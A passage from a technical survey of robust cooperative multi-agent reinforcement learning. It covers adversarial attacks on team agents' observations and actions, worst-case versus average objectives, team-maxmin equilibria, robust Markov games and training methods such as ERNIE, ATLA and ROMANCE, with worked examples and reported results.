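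A worst-case attack on observations cannot be modelled as a single fixed environment. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, explain why for a single agent. A standard partially observable model has fixed probabilities for what the agent sees in each state, but a worst-case attacker sets those probabilities in response to the agent's policy. They also prove that in some problems no policy, even one with memory, is the best defence from every starting state. They therefore fix the distribution of starting states and solve a two-player game in which only the attacker sees everything. This requires heavy computation, and one of their larger tests is the Atari game Freeway with a horizon of 12 steps.

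Most robust training saves computation by alternating between training the attacker and training the team. While the team's policy stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem. Researchers then freeze the trained attacker, train the team in the environment it creates, and repeat. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the attacker's state is the game's state plus its remaining budget, its action is to choose a victim or no one, and its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues also held the policy fixed to train an attacker that alters simulated robots' observations. It lowered a four-legged robot's average score from 5,687 to −872, whereas the strongest of five other attacks lowered it to 268.

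The equivalence holds in each half of this cycle, but that does not make the cycle converge. If agent 1 plays joint, the best attacker overrides the partner every time. Agent 1 then switches to solo, and the attacker's actions no longer make any difference. If the attacker's rule drifts back to leaving the partner alone, joint becomes the best choice again and the cycle can repeat.

### Agents with memory

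Lee and colleagues prove their result for policies that depend only on the current observation. QMIX agents use their whole history, so the value of a state is no longer well defined. The same battle state can lead to different outcomes when the marines' histories differ.

The equivalence survives if one compares whole games instead of single states. With $\rho_0$ for the distribution of starting states and $\hat{\boldsymbol\tau}_t$ for the agents' histories of altered observations and intended actions, the probability of any particular course of play is

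$$\rho_0(s_0) \prod_t f_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol o}_t \mid O(s_t))\; \boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a_t \mid \hat{\boldsymbol\tau}_t)\; \pi_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol a}_t \mid s_t, \boldsymbol a_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \hat{\boldsymbol a}_t) .$$

This product and the rewards at each step are the same in the attacked game and in the induced environment. The expected return is therefore also the same, whether or not the policies have memory.

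The extension is useful because memory is a large part of coping with false observations. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid with a target and several traps, where the attacker can make the agent believe it is in a neighbouring cell. An agent whose policy is perfect without an attack repeatedly walks into a trap. A standard solver found a policy with only eight memory states that got close to the full reward against the same attacker. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, so neural-network errors cannot explain the first agent's failure.

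Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments support this. They trained agents against learned attackers, with and without memory (a recurrent network), and recorded each agent's lowest average score under six kinds of attack. Memory raised that score for all four robots, from 2,213 to 3,219 for a two-legged walker and from 33 to 716 for the four-legged one. Scores varied widely between episodes, so the smaller gains are less certain. Memory without adversarial training did not make the agents robust, and the four-legged robot's score was −513.

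### A partition the agents cannot see

The theorem also requires the state to include everything the attacker's rule depends on. Yuan and colleagues therefore add the attacker's remaining budget to the state, since an attacker with no interventions left behaves differently from one with eight.

Lee and colleagues' attacker depends on two things that their formal model leaves out. The first is the agents' joint history, which the attacker uses to pick actions, although in the model it uses only the current state and the intended actions. The second is a group partition, a division of the team into two groups that the training program draws afresh for each episode. On 8m, the smaller group may contain zero to four of the eight marines, which makes 163 possible groups.

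The theorem holds again if the state includes the history and the partition. However, the agents never observe the partition, which stays fixed throughout the episode.

A longer version of joint or solo shows why that matters. Suppose agent 1 plays ten rounds and sees what each one pays. Before the first round, a fair coin decides whether the attacker will override the partner in all ten rounds or in none. An agent without memory earns 0.5 per round on average from joint and 0.6 from solo, so it plays solo and collects 6. An agent with memory can try joint once and go back to solo if it fails. It expects

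$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12\,(0 + 9 \cdot 0.6) = 7.7 .$$

If the attacker tossed a new coin in every round, a failure in the first round would not help predict the second, and the best possible total would again be 6. The chance of an override in any given round is one half in both versions, so testing the partner is worthwhile only because the attack persists from one round to the next.

The hidden partition also affects the centralised part of training. Yuan and colleagues give QMIX's mixing network both the remaining budget and the game's state. In Lee and colleagues' published loss, the mixing network gets the game's state but not the partition. The same battle can have a higher value under one partition than under another, so where the agents' histories do not reveal the partition, the network can only learn an average value across partitions.

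### An environment that drifts

Assuming a fixed attacker is also an idealisation, because the attacker usually changes while the team is learning. Lee and colleagues use an attacker that relies on estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They update the networks behind these estimates in every training iteration, using the team's latest behaviour, and raise the probability of an attack as the team improves. Each version of the attacker induces its own environment, and the theorem holds for each separately, so the team is learning in a sequence of environments.

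This weakens an assumption behind training QMIX on stored games, that old games remain good evidence of how the environment responds to an action. Without an attacker, the assumption holds even after the team changes its policy, because the rules stay the same. If the attacker changes, however, old games reflect its earlier behavior. Suppose $p$ has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and half the stored games come from each period. Joint then averages 0.65 in the records, so agent 1 keeps choosing it even though its value is now only 0.5.

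Lee, Hwang and colleagues write that Yuan and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence, but it proves only that the attacked game and the induced environment have the same best policy. It doesn't prove that QMIX finds that policy, even with an attacker that never changes. Yuan and colleagues' training procedure stays closer to the theorem's conditions. In their pseudocode, a small set of attackers stays fixed while the team learns from games it has just played against them, and the attackers change only afterward. This happens 800 times over a full run, so the environment still changes, but not while the team is adapting to it.

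## What the team should maximise when attacks are uncertain

A team can train against any one attacker by treating that attacker as part of the game, but the designer rarely knows which attacker the team will meet. The right policy then depends on what the team is supposed to maximise.

### The average and the worst case

A designer who can put a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ on the possible attackers $\xi$ can maximise the team's average return. Without one, the designer can fall back on the worst case over the set $\mathcal B$:

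$$J_{\text{avg}}(\boldsymbol\pi) = \mathbb E_{\xi \sim \mathcal D}\big[V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^\xi)\big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{worst}}(\boldsymbol\pi) = \min_{\xi \in \mathcal B} V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^\xi) .$$

The two objectives disagree in the joint-or-solo game if the override probability $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7.

| Choice | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.7$ | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
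| Joint | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Solo | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Joint earns more on average, but solo earns more in the worst case. Randomising between them doesn't improve on solo's worst case, because an agent that plays joint with probability $q$ earns $0.6 - 0.3q$ when $p = 0.7$, which is highest at $q = 0$.

Averaging makes sense when most of the danger comes from faults, because engineers can measure how often motors and radios fail. Training is also easy, since the program just draws an attacker at random for each episode. But if the assumed distribution is wrong, averaging can favour the worse policy. If $w$ is the chance that $p = 0.7$, joint averages $1 - 0.7w$, which beats solo as long as $w$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. A designer who estimates 50% when the truth is 65% will choose joint and get 0.545 instead of 0.6. Against a saboteur there may be no stable frequency to estimate,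 since the saboteur can study the team and pick the attack that hurts most.

The worst case needs no frequencies and gives a floor that holds for every attacker in the set. Critics object that it makes teams too cautious. Even if $w$ were only 1%, the worst-case choice would still be solo, for 0.6, when joint would average 0.993. But part of the blame belongs to the choice of set. If the largest $p$ in the set were 0.3, the worst-case choice would be joint, with a guarantee of 0.7. Someone still has to decide how bad an attack to allow for, and that decision is as much a guess as a probability would be. (Agents that update their beliefs about a partner during play can sometimes avoid the dilemma, but that requires a different kind of policy.)

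### Two defenders and a coin

What a team can guarantee also depends on whether its members can coordinate their random choices. Suppose two defenders and an attacker each pick left or right at the same moment. The team scores 1 if the defenders pick the same side and the attacker picks the other, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows how the defenders randomise but not which sides they will pick. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game played with pennies.

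- **Fixed choices guarantee 0.** If both defenders always go left, so does the attacker. If they always split up, they never score at all.
- **Independent coins guarantee 1/4.** Let the defenders go left with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The team scores $xy$ on average if the attacker goes right and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if it goes left. Multiplied together, these two scores make $x(1-x) \cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$. They can't both exceed 1/4, and two fair coins achieve exactly 1/4 each way.
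- **A shared coin guarantees 1/2.** Both defenders go left on heads and right on tails, so whichever side the attacker picks, they are on the other one half the time. They can't do better, because an attacker that tosses a fair coin of its own holds any team to 1/2.

With independent coins, it matters who commits first. Let $u(x,y,z)$ be the team's average score when the attacker goes left with probability $z$. If the defenders commit first, they get 1/4. If the attacker commits first, the defenders can both go to the side it is less likely to pick and score the larger of $z$ and $1-z$. The attacker's best choice is then $z = 1/2$, so

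$$\max_{x,y}\, \min_z\, u(x,y,z) = \tfrac14 \;<\; \tfrac12 = \min_z\, \max_{x,y}\, u(x,y,z) .$$

In a two-player game of this kind, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the maximin and minimax values equal, provided each player can mix any two of its strategies. For the team, an even mix of "both left" and "both right" requires a shared coin, because no pair of independent coins can reproduce it.

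This gap affects any method that alternates between training the attacker and training the team. When the team trains against a frozen attacker, it chooses its policy after the attacker's is fixed, so its training score can be higher than the score it can guarantee. In this example, the team could learn "both left" against a fair-coin attacker and score 1/2, then fall to 0 once the attacker retrains.

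The idea behind the figure of 1/4 goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which studied teams that can agree on a plan beforehand but must randomise separately. It called the plan with the highest guaranteed score a team-maxmin strategy. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) restates its theorem that every such strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium gives the team more. In the example's equilibrium, all three players toss fair coins. The two defenders could double their score by both switching to "always left", but this is still an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone.

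Other equilibria can be much worse. If all three players always go left, the team scores 0, yet neither defender can raise the score alone, because splitting up also scores 0. Agents that learn by adjusting one at a time could get stuck there. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that the worst equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the team-maxmin one, even with two teammates and two actions each.

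Basilico and colleagues also measure how much a team loses by acting separately. Their "price of uncorrelation" is the ratio of the shared-coin guarantee to the independent one. For $k$ teammates with $m$ actions each, it is at most $m^{k-1}$, and some games, including the defender game, reach that limit. With eight defenders who must all pick the same side, a shared coin guarantees 1/2 but independent coins guarantee only 1/256. Computing the best independent plan is also hard, so they offer a quick approximation that starts from the best shared plan. One agent plays its own actions with the same frequencies as in that plan, and each of the others picks uniformly at random among the actions the plan ever gives it. This always secures at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of the shared-coin guarantee.

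### A seed agreed in training

Agents that train together could carry a shared random seed, a number from which each agent's program generates the same sequence of random-looking choices. This would let the defenders coordinate their random choices without exchanging messages during play. Farina points out that they need not talk beforehand either if they can all read a common signal such as a clock.

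A shared seed restores 1/2 only if the attacker doesn't know it. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) defines the benefit of shared randomness on the condition that it stays hidden from the opponent. An attacker who has the seed can predict every choice and hold the team to 0, which is worse than the 1/4 from independent coins. If the seed is fixed once in training, the same sequence restarts in every game, so an attacker who has watched one game can predict the next. Using a new seed for each game prevents this, but it doesn't help against a hijacked teammate, who has the seed too.

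The defenders must also read the same entry of the sequence at the same time. If one is an entry behind, its choices are unrelated to its partner's and the guarantee drops back to 1/4.

Ordinary training gives agents no reason to use a shared random number, because some fixed joint choice does at least as well as a random one against any attacker whose rule stays fixed. QMIX agents take their highest-valued action in deployment. To coordinate random choices, they would need the shared random number as an extra input and training against an attacker that keeps exploiting predictable choices.

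### Uncertain transition probabilities

Friction, weather and wear can also change how the world responds to the team, even without an attacker. A robust Markov game represents this uncertainty by replacing the single transition rule $P$ with an uncertainty set, a collection of rules close to $P$. Each player then maximises its own worst-case return over the set. A cooperative team is the special case in which all players share one reward and one uncertainty set.

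Most of this work uses rectangular sets, which let the worst case vary freely from one combination of state and joint action to the next. The robust value of a joint action then satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

$$Q(s,\boldsymbol a) = R(s,\boldsymbol a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal P_{s,\boldsymbol a}} \mathbb E_{s' \sim P}\Big[\max_{\boldsymbol a'} Q(s',\boldsymbol a')\Big] .$$

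Two definitions of "close" are common. In a contamination set, the next state follows the normal rule with probability $1-\rho$ and can be anything with probability $\rho$. A total-variation set contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the normal one, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

An uncertainty model with the same $\rho$ for every action does not represent a hijacked partner well. Consider a version of joint-or-solo where joint normally leads to a state worth 1 and solo to a state worth 0.6, and the worst case moves a share $\rho$ of the probability to a state worth 0. Joint is then worth $1-\rho$ and solo $0.6(1-\rho)$, so joint is better at every $\rho$ below 1. The agent should switch to solo at $\rho = 0.4$, but it does so only if the designer applies the uncertainty to joint alone, which keeps solo worth 0.6.

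The minimum is also taken after the team picks its joint action, so randomising can't help the team. If the uncertainty set let the attacker in the defender game pick either side, every joint action would have a robust value of 0, with or without a shared coin. Rectangular sets are therefore a better model of unpredictable physics than of an opponent who has to move without seeing the team's choice.

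### Keeping separate choices consistent

In QMIX, the agents' separate choices together form the best joint action, but this can fail when the team optimises for the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents, two actions each and two possible models of the world.

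| Joint action (agent 1, agent 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under model $P_1$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Value under model $P_2$ | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Worst case | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Under each model, the team's value is the sum of the two agents' values. Agent 1's actions 1 and 2 are worth 0 and 0.3 under $P_1$, and 0.2 and 0.1 under $P_2$. Agent 2's are worth 0.7 and 0.4 under $P_1$, and 0.5 and 0.6 under $P_2$. If each agent maximises its own worst-case value, agent 1 picks action 2 (0.1 rather than 0) and agent 2 picks action 1 (0.5 rather than 0.4). Together these choices guarantee the team 0.6, although (1, 1) and (2, 2) both guarantee 0.7.

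Qu and colleagues therefore require the agents' separate choices to form a joint action with the highest robust value for the team, a condition they call distributionally robust individual-global-max (IGM). They meet this condition by giving each agent its own values from one shared worst-case model.

Their Theorem 1 requires only that the shared model be worst for the team's best joint action, which is too weak a condition. In the example, both models give (1, 1) the same 0.7, so either would qualify. But the separate values from $P_1$ lead the agents back to (2, 1), and those from $P_2$ lead them to (1, 2), which guarantees only 0.4. The shared model has to be worst for every joint action at once. Rectangular sets always contain such a model, which in this example combines the 0.4 from $P_1$ with the 0.6 from $P_2$. The training algorithms avoid the problem because they learn the robust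 team value directly and split it into separate values.

However, the split may not be exact. In the bottom row of the table, agent 1 should match its partner. QMIX cannot represent this pattern, even though each of the two models splits exactly on its own. Qu and colleagues also give a reverse example, where the normal model cannot be split exactly into a sum but the worst case can.

In training, only the target changes. The method assumes a "fail state" in which the team earns nothing more, so the worst case always moves probability there. With $V$ for the best robust value at the next step, and expectations under the normal rule, the targets are

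$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E[V] \quad \text{(contamination)}, \qquad r + \gamma \max_{\eta}\big\{\mathbb E[\min(V,\eta)] - \rho\,\eta\big\} \quad \text{(total variation)} .$$

The second formula removes probability $\rho$ from the best outcomes, and a small extra network learns the cut-off $\eta$. If the next state is worth 1 or 0.6 with equal probability and $\rho = 0.1$, its value is 0.72 under contamination and 0.70 under total variation.

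The contamination target is the ordinary QMIX target with a lower discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective discount factor is 0.891. Any benefit comes from giving less weight to distant rewards.

Qu and colleagues evaluated both versions on a simulator of heating and cooling in buildings, training each team in one setting and testing it in others. The table shows normalised returns when both the climate and the season changed, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors. QTRAN is a value-decomposition method with a looser condition than QMIX's. The "group" method trains on several environments and optimises for the worst of them.

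| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| Group method | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Robust training beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, by between 4% and 43%, though the paper's text gives the range as 10 to 40%. Only the VDN gains are clearly larger than the noise. QMIX's larger gain, 0.042, is smaller than the standard error of either average. When only the season changed, the total-variation version gained 0.021 with VDN and QMIX and 0.045 with QTRAN, while the contamination version did slightly worse than ordinary training with VDN.

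The StarCraft test used three stalkers against five zealots, with random noise added to the enemy positions that each agent observed. Only the contamination version was tested. As $\rho$ grew, the win rate first rose above that of ordinary training and then fell, which Qu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. However, robust training sometimes improved results even in the environment where the team had trained, so caution does not always reduce ordinary performance. For the building tests, they chose $\rho$ by checking results in two other climates. This is a sensible way to limit caution, but it again requires a judgement about which changes are likely.

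They also prove that the robust value is a lower bound on the true value whenever the test environment lies inside the uncertainty set. This guarantee doesn't cover the StarCraft test, because a contamination set keeps at least $1-\rho$ of the probability on what would normally happen, whereas the noise alters practically every sighting of an enemy. The theory also assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, which is untrue in StarCraft when an enemy is out of every agent's sight. No test included an adversarial partner, so the results support the method only against changed conditions and noisy sensors.

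### Data needed as agents are added

The simplest way to learn robust values is to estimate the transition probabilities for every joint action, and eight marines have about 816 million of those. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this growth is avoidable for rectangular total-variation sets. Let $S$ be the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in a game, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$, $A_*$ the largest of these, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With the same $\rho$ for every player, let $D$ be the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the earlier bound and the new one on the number of simulated transitions are

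$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4} .$$

Adding a marine with 13 actions multiplies the first bound by 13 but barely changes the second. Wang's algorithm samples only the joint actions the players try while learning. A single sampled next state can't give an unbiased estimate of a worst case, so the algorithm draws a batch each time, and all the players learn from it.

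The new bound can be smaller or larger than the old one, depending on the error allowed. For eight marines in a 100-step game with at most 1 point per step and $\rho = 0.1$, it is about six times smaller at an error of 1 point, but about 16 times larger at an error of 0.1. Even at an error of 1 point, the new bound is roughly $10^{15}$ samples per state. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of states by describing each state and action with $d$ features. Its bound is $H^9 d^3/\varepsilon^4$, and $H^9$ alone is $10^{18}$ in a 100-step game. It also uses a different uncertainty set, which averages over the partners' actions before taking the worst case.

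Both results concern a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, which may be a poor outcome for a team. In such an equilibrium, a rule recommends joint actions, possibly using shared randomness, and no player can raise its own worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. The earlier game pays 8 if both agents choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ. Always recommending A to both is such an equilibrium even with no uncertainty, because an agent that switches alone gets 1 instead of 2. An algorithm could therefore meet the guarantee and leave the team with 2 when it could have had 8.

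The bounds above also assume a simulator that can start from any state. If agents learn only by playing in the normal environment, a perturbation may take them to states they have never visited. In general they can't be sure of closing the gap to the best robust policy, however long they play. Gai and Shi therefore study a second setting in which agents also practise in environments perturbed to their disadvantage, much as teams do when they train against simulated attackers. Over $T$ games, the average shortfall per game then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

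## Attackers that lower the estimated value of the team's actions

A simulated attacker needs some way to pick actions that hurt the team. Value decomposition supplies a cheap one, because QMIX agents already estimate a value for each of their actions. The attacker makes its victim, agent $i$, take the action with the lowest value instead of the highest:

$$\hat a^i = \arg\min_{a}\, Q^i(\tau^i, a) .$$

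Lee and colleagues describe lowering the estimated value of the team's actions as a common way to attack teams trained with CTDE. Lin and colleagues used this attack, which needs no training, on their stalker.

### One marine, three actions

Suppose a marine can shoot a weakened enemy, stop or retreat. Its partner's chosen action has a value of 4, and in this state the mixing network computes $Q_{tot} = 2Q^1 + Q^2$.

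| Marine's action | Its own value $Q^1$ | Team value $Q_{tot}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 6 | 16 |
| Stop | 1 | 6 |
| Retreat | 3 | 10 |

The marine intends to shoot, and the attacker makes it stop. An attacker that minimizes $Q_{tot}$ instead of $Q^1$ picks the same action, because in QMIX the team value never falls when an agent's own value rises. But with $Q_{tot}$ the attacker can also measure how much the team value drops, here by 10 points, and compare that drop across agents and time steps.

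The rule leaves open which agent to attack and when. Attackers differ mainly in how they make those two decisions.

### Training the team and the attacker in turn

Alternating training goes back to robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for single agents. An adversary disturbs chosen joints of a simulated robot, and the robot learns to do its task despite the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as a robot that could cope with changes in mass, length or friction.

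A robot that trains with one adversary can learn to handle that adversary and little else. To address this, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced RAP in 2020, which trains a population of adversaries and draws one at random for each game. Training with a single adversary and RAP both later became standard baselines for robust teams.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, applied worst-case training to multi-agent learning because an agent's policy may work well only with the partners or opponents it trained with. Their method, M3DDPG, builds on MADDPG, in which each agent has an actor that chooses continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, and a critic that receives every agent's actions during training. When M3DDPG computes agent $i$'s training target, it assumes that all the other agents act to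 make the critic's value estimate, $Q^i$, as low as possible.

With continuous actions, the program cannot list every possibility and take the minimum. M3DDPG instead moves each other agent's action a short way in the direction that lowers $Q^i$ fastest:

$$\hat a^j = a^j - \eta\, \nabla_{a^j} Q^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^n) \quad \text{for } j \ne i .$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how hostile the other agents appear. Taking this step avoids training a separate attacker, but it finds only actions that are close to the original ones and slightly worse. Li, Wu and colleagues found that agents trained this way did significantly better than agents trained with existing methods in four environments that mixed cooperation and competition.

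Later work tried to find the inner minimum more reliably. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) used a convex relaxation, which replaces the minimisation over the neural network with a simpler problem that is feasible to solve. Researchers are still working to stabilise minimax training, and *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes a fractional objective for this.

### False observations

An attacker that can alter only observations needs a way to find harmful ones. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which originally served to fool image classifiers. Let $\ell$ measure how unlikely the agent is to take its original action. The attacker computes how $\ell$ changes with each input and moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

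$$\hat o = o + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o\, \ell\big) .$$

Small changes to many inputs add up when their effects are all in the same direction. Suppose a marine scores shooting 1 point above retreating, and each of its 80 inputs changes that margin by 0.5 points per unit. Moving every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction lowers the margin by $80 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 2$ points, so the marine retreats. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically changes by about 0.22 points.

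The attacker can also try to make an agent take a particular action. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first chooses a critical agent and its worst action, then uses FGSM to find an observation that leads the agent to take that action.

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, measured the damage done by changing agents' observations with a single gradient step. Four agents with the same neural network had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Each saw a small window of ones and zeros marking obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. Without an attack, 95.8% of agents reached their goals. When the attacker could change each number by up to 0.2, only 2.5% did. An agent that stepped the wrong way blocked a neighbour, and the whole team jammed.

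Training on attacked observations, with penalties for reacting to small changes, raised the share of agents that arrived under the worst attack to 59.2%. Adding a term that encourages the policy to keep its preferred action under random noise raised this share to an average of 77.5% over three runs, and about 95% of agents still arrived when there was no attack. Ahmed computed the training attacks from a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attacks instead came from the policy in training, its choices became almost deterministic within a few iterations, so continually updating the attacker is not always an improvement.

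FGSM is also limited to the present step, so changing an action in a harmless moment counts as much as changing one at the height of a battle. Zhang and colleagues instead train an attacker network on the agent's reward with the sign reversed, which lets it account for the rest of the game. The network proposes a change to the observation, and the program clips that change to the permitted size. The attacker needs no access to the agent's gradients. In their training method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the attacker and the agent take turns making one update each.

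Alternating training may have no best defence to find, as with the single agents that Kaplowitz and colleagues studied. In *What is the Solution for State Adversarial Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Su and colleagues show that optimal policies and robust Nash equilibria do not always exist when attackers alter a team's observations. They instead look for policies that maximise the worst-case expected state value, and prove that such policies exist when states and actions are finite.

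### Penalising sharp reactions

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, discourage agents from reacting strongly to small changes. Their method, ERNIE, adds a penalty to each agent's training loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid o^i + \delta),\; \pi^i(\cdot \mid o^i)\big) ,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. The penalty is high if some small change $\delta$ to the observation would greatly alter the agent's behaviour. Gradient steps find an approximate worst $\delta$, and training then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference.

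Bukharin and colleagues support this with a bound. Call a policy $L$-smooth if changing the observation by a distance $d$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Ld$, summed over all actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker can shift each observation by at most $\epsilon$, the attack changes the policy's value by at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $20{,}000\,L\epsilon$. The values of any two policies differ by at most 200 in this setting, so the bound is informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01. The attacker could then shift at most half a percentage point of probability from some actions to others. Few useful policies are that insensitive, so the bound shows why smoothness helps but rarely provides a useful guarantee.

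Bukharin and colleagues also prove that a smooth policy can be nearly optimal if rewards and transitions change gradually with the state. The permitted $L$ grows with $|\mathcal A| \log |\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For a team, $\mathcal A$ is the set of joint actions, which is so large even for eight marines that the limit on $L$ is too loose to be useful in practice. StarCraft also has abrupt boundaries. A marine can shoot an enemy just inside its range but not one just outside, so a good policy should sometimes react sharply to a small change in distance. They reply that the best policy in such an environment may be fragile, so a smoother one could do better under perturbation.

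ERNIE has a second penalty, meant to handle malicious partners, that limits how much the estimated team value changes when a few agents' actions change for the worse. The penalty conflicts with accurate value estimates when a partner's action does affect the team's results.

To stabilise training, ERNIE accounts for how the attacker's best $\delta$ changes when the policy changes. This makes training a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and anticipates the follower's response. In tests with traffic lights and simple moving particles, Bukharin and colleagues found that ERNIE improved robustness to noise, changed dynamics and malicious actions without making the agents less efficient.

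Smoothness and learned attackers address different problems. Smoothness keeps a neural network from overreacting to noise, but a policy can still choose badly when given a plausible false observation. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on simulated robots. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives average scores without an attack and under the most harmful of six attacks. The agents trained with the learned attacker had memory.

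| Training | Four-legged robot, no attack | Four-legged robot, worst attack | Cheetah-like runner, no attack | Cheetah-like runner, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Both | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on both robots and reduced the score without attacks less than smoothness alone did. On a one-legged hopper, a stronger smoothness penalty could not match the learned attacker. The hopper's score without attacks fell from 3,705 at the usual penalty setting to 1,436 at the highest.

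### A director and a generator

*Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) adapts ATLA to QMIX teams. It also splits the attacker into a director and an actor, because learning to alter all 80 of a marine's inputs is harder than learning which action to cause. The director learns from the team's reversed rewards how to change the agents' policies. The actor then uses gradient steps such as FGSM to find observations that produce that change.

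*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to keep teams from overfitting to one kind of false observation. Its Stochastic Director (SDor) chooses how the agents' policies should change, and a generator (STor) produces the false observations. A loss function measures the difference between the changes SDor chose and those STor's observations caused. Both parts train alongside the team.

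SDor's objective combines low team reward with high entropy, which means spreading out the attacker's choices. For a single decision, the best balance is to pick each action with probability proportional to $\exp(-Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. With the team values from the marine example and $\alpha = 4$, the attacker would choose stop 69% of the time, retreat 25% and shoot 6%. The team would therefore also practice against actions that are not quite the worst.

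Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy of their attacker, SDor, converges to a global optimum, but this does not guarantee that a team trained against it will be robust. They report that their teams withstood a variety of false observations in StarCraft II and simulated driving better than teams trained with earlier methods, and still performed very well without an attack.

### ROMANCE: a varied population of attackers

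ROMANCE, the method Yuan and colleagues use to train teams, attacks actions directly. An attacked agent is made to take the action with the lowest estimated value, so each attacker only has to learn whom to attack and when. Each attacker can change at most $K$ actions.

An attacker that learns only from reward tends to use up its budget too early. Yuan and colleagues therefore charge it for attacking often. Let $v(\cdot \mid s, k)$ be the attacker's probabilities of choosing each victim or no one, when it has $k$ attacks left. It maximises

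$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(v(\cdot \mid s_t, k_t)\,\|\, p_{ref}\big)\Big)\Big] .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference $p_{ref}$ gives "no attack" a probability of $1-\delta$ and divides the small remainder $\delta$ equally among the agents. The best response has a simple form, with $\bar Q$ for the attacker's own value estimate:

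$$v(i \mid s, k) \propto p_{ref}(i)\, \exp\!\big(\bar Q(s,k,i)/\lambda\big) .$$

With eight agents and $\delta = 0.1$, "no attack" starts 72 times as likely as attacking any particular marine. The attacker prefers attacking that marine to waiting only if the attack is worth at least $\lambda \ln 72 \approx 4.3\lambda$ more.

The loss $L_{adv}$ for a population of $n_p$ attackers is the average of their individual losses $L_{opt}$, minus $\alpha$ times a variety term $L_{div}$:

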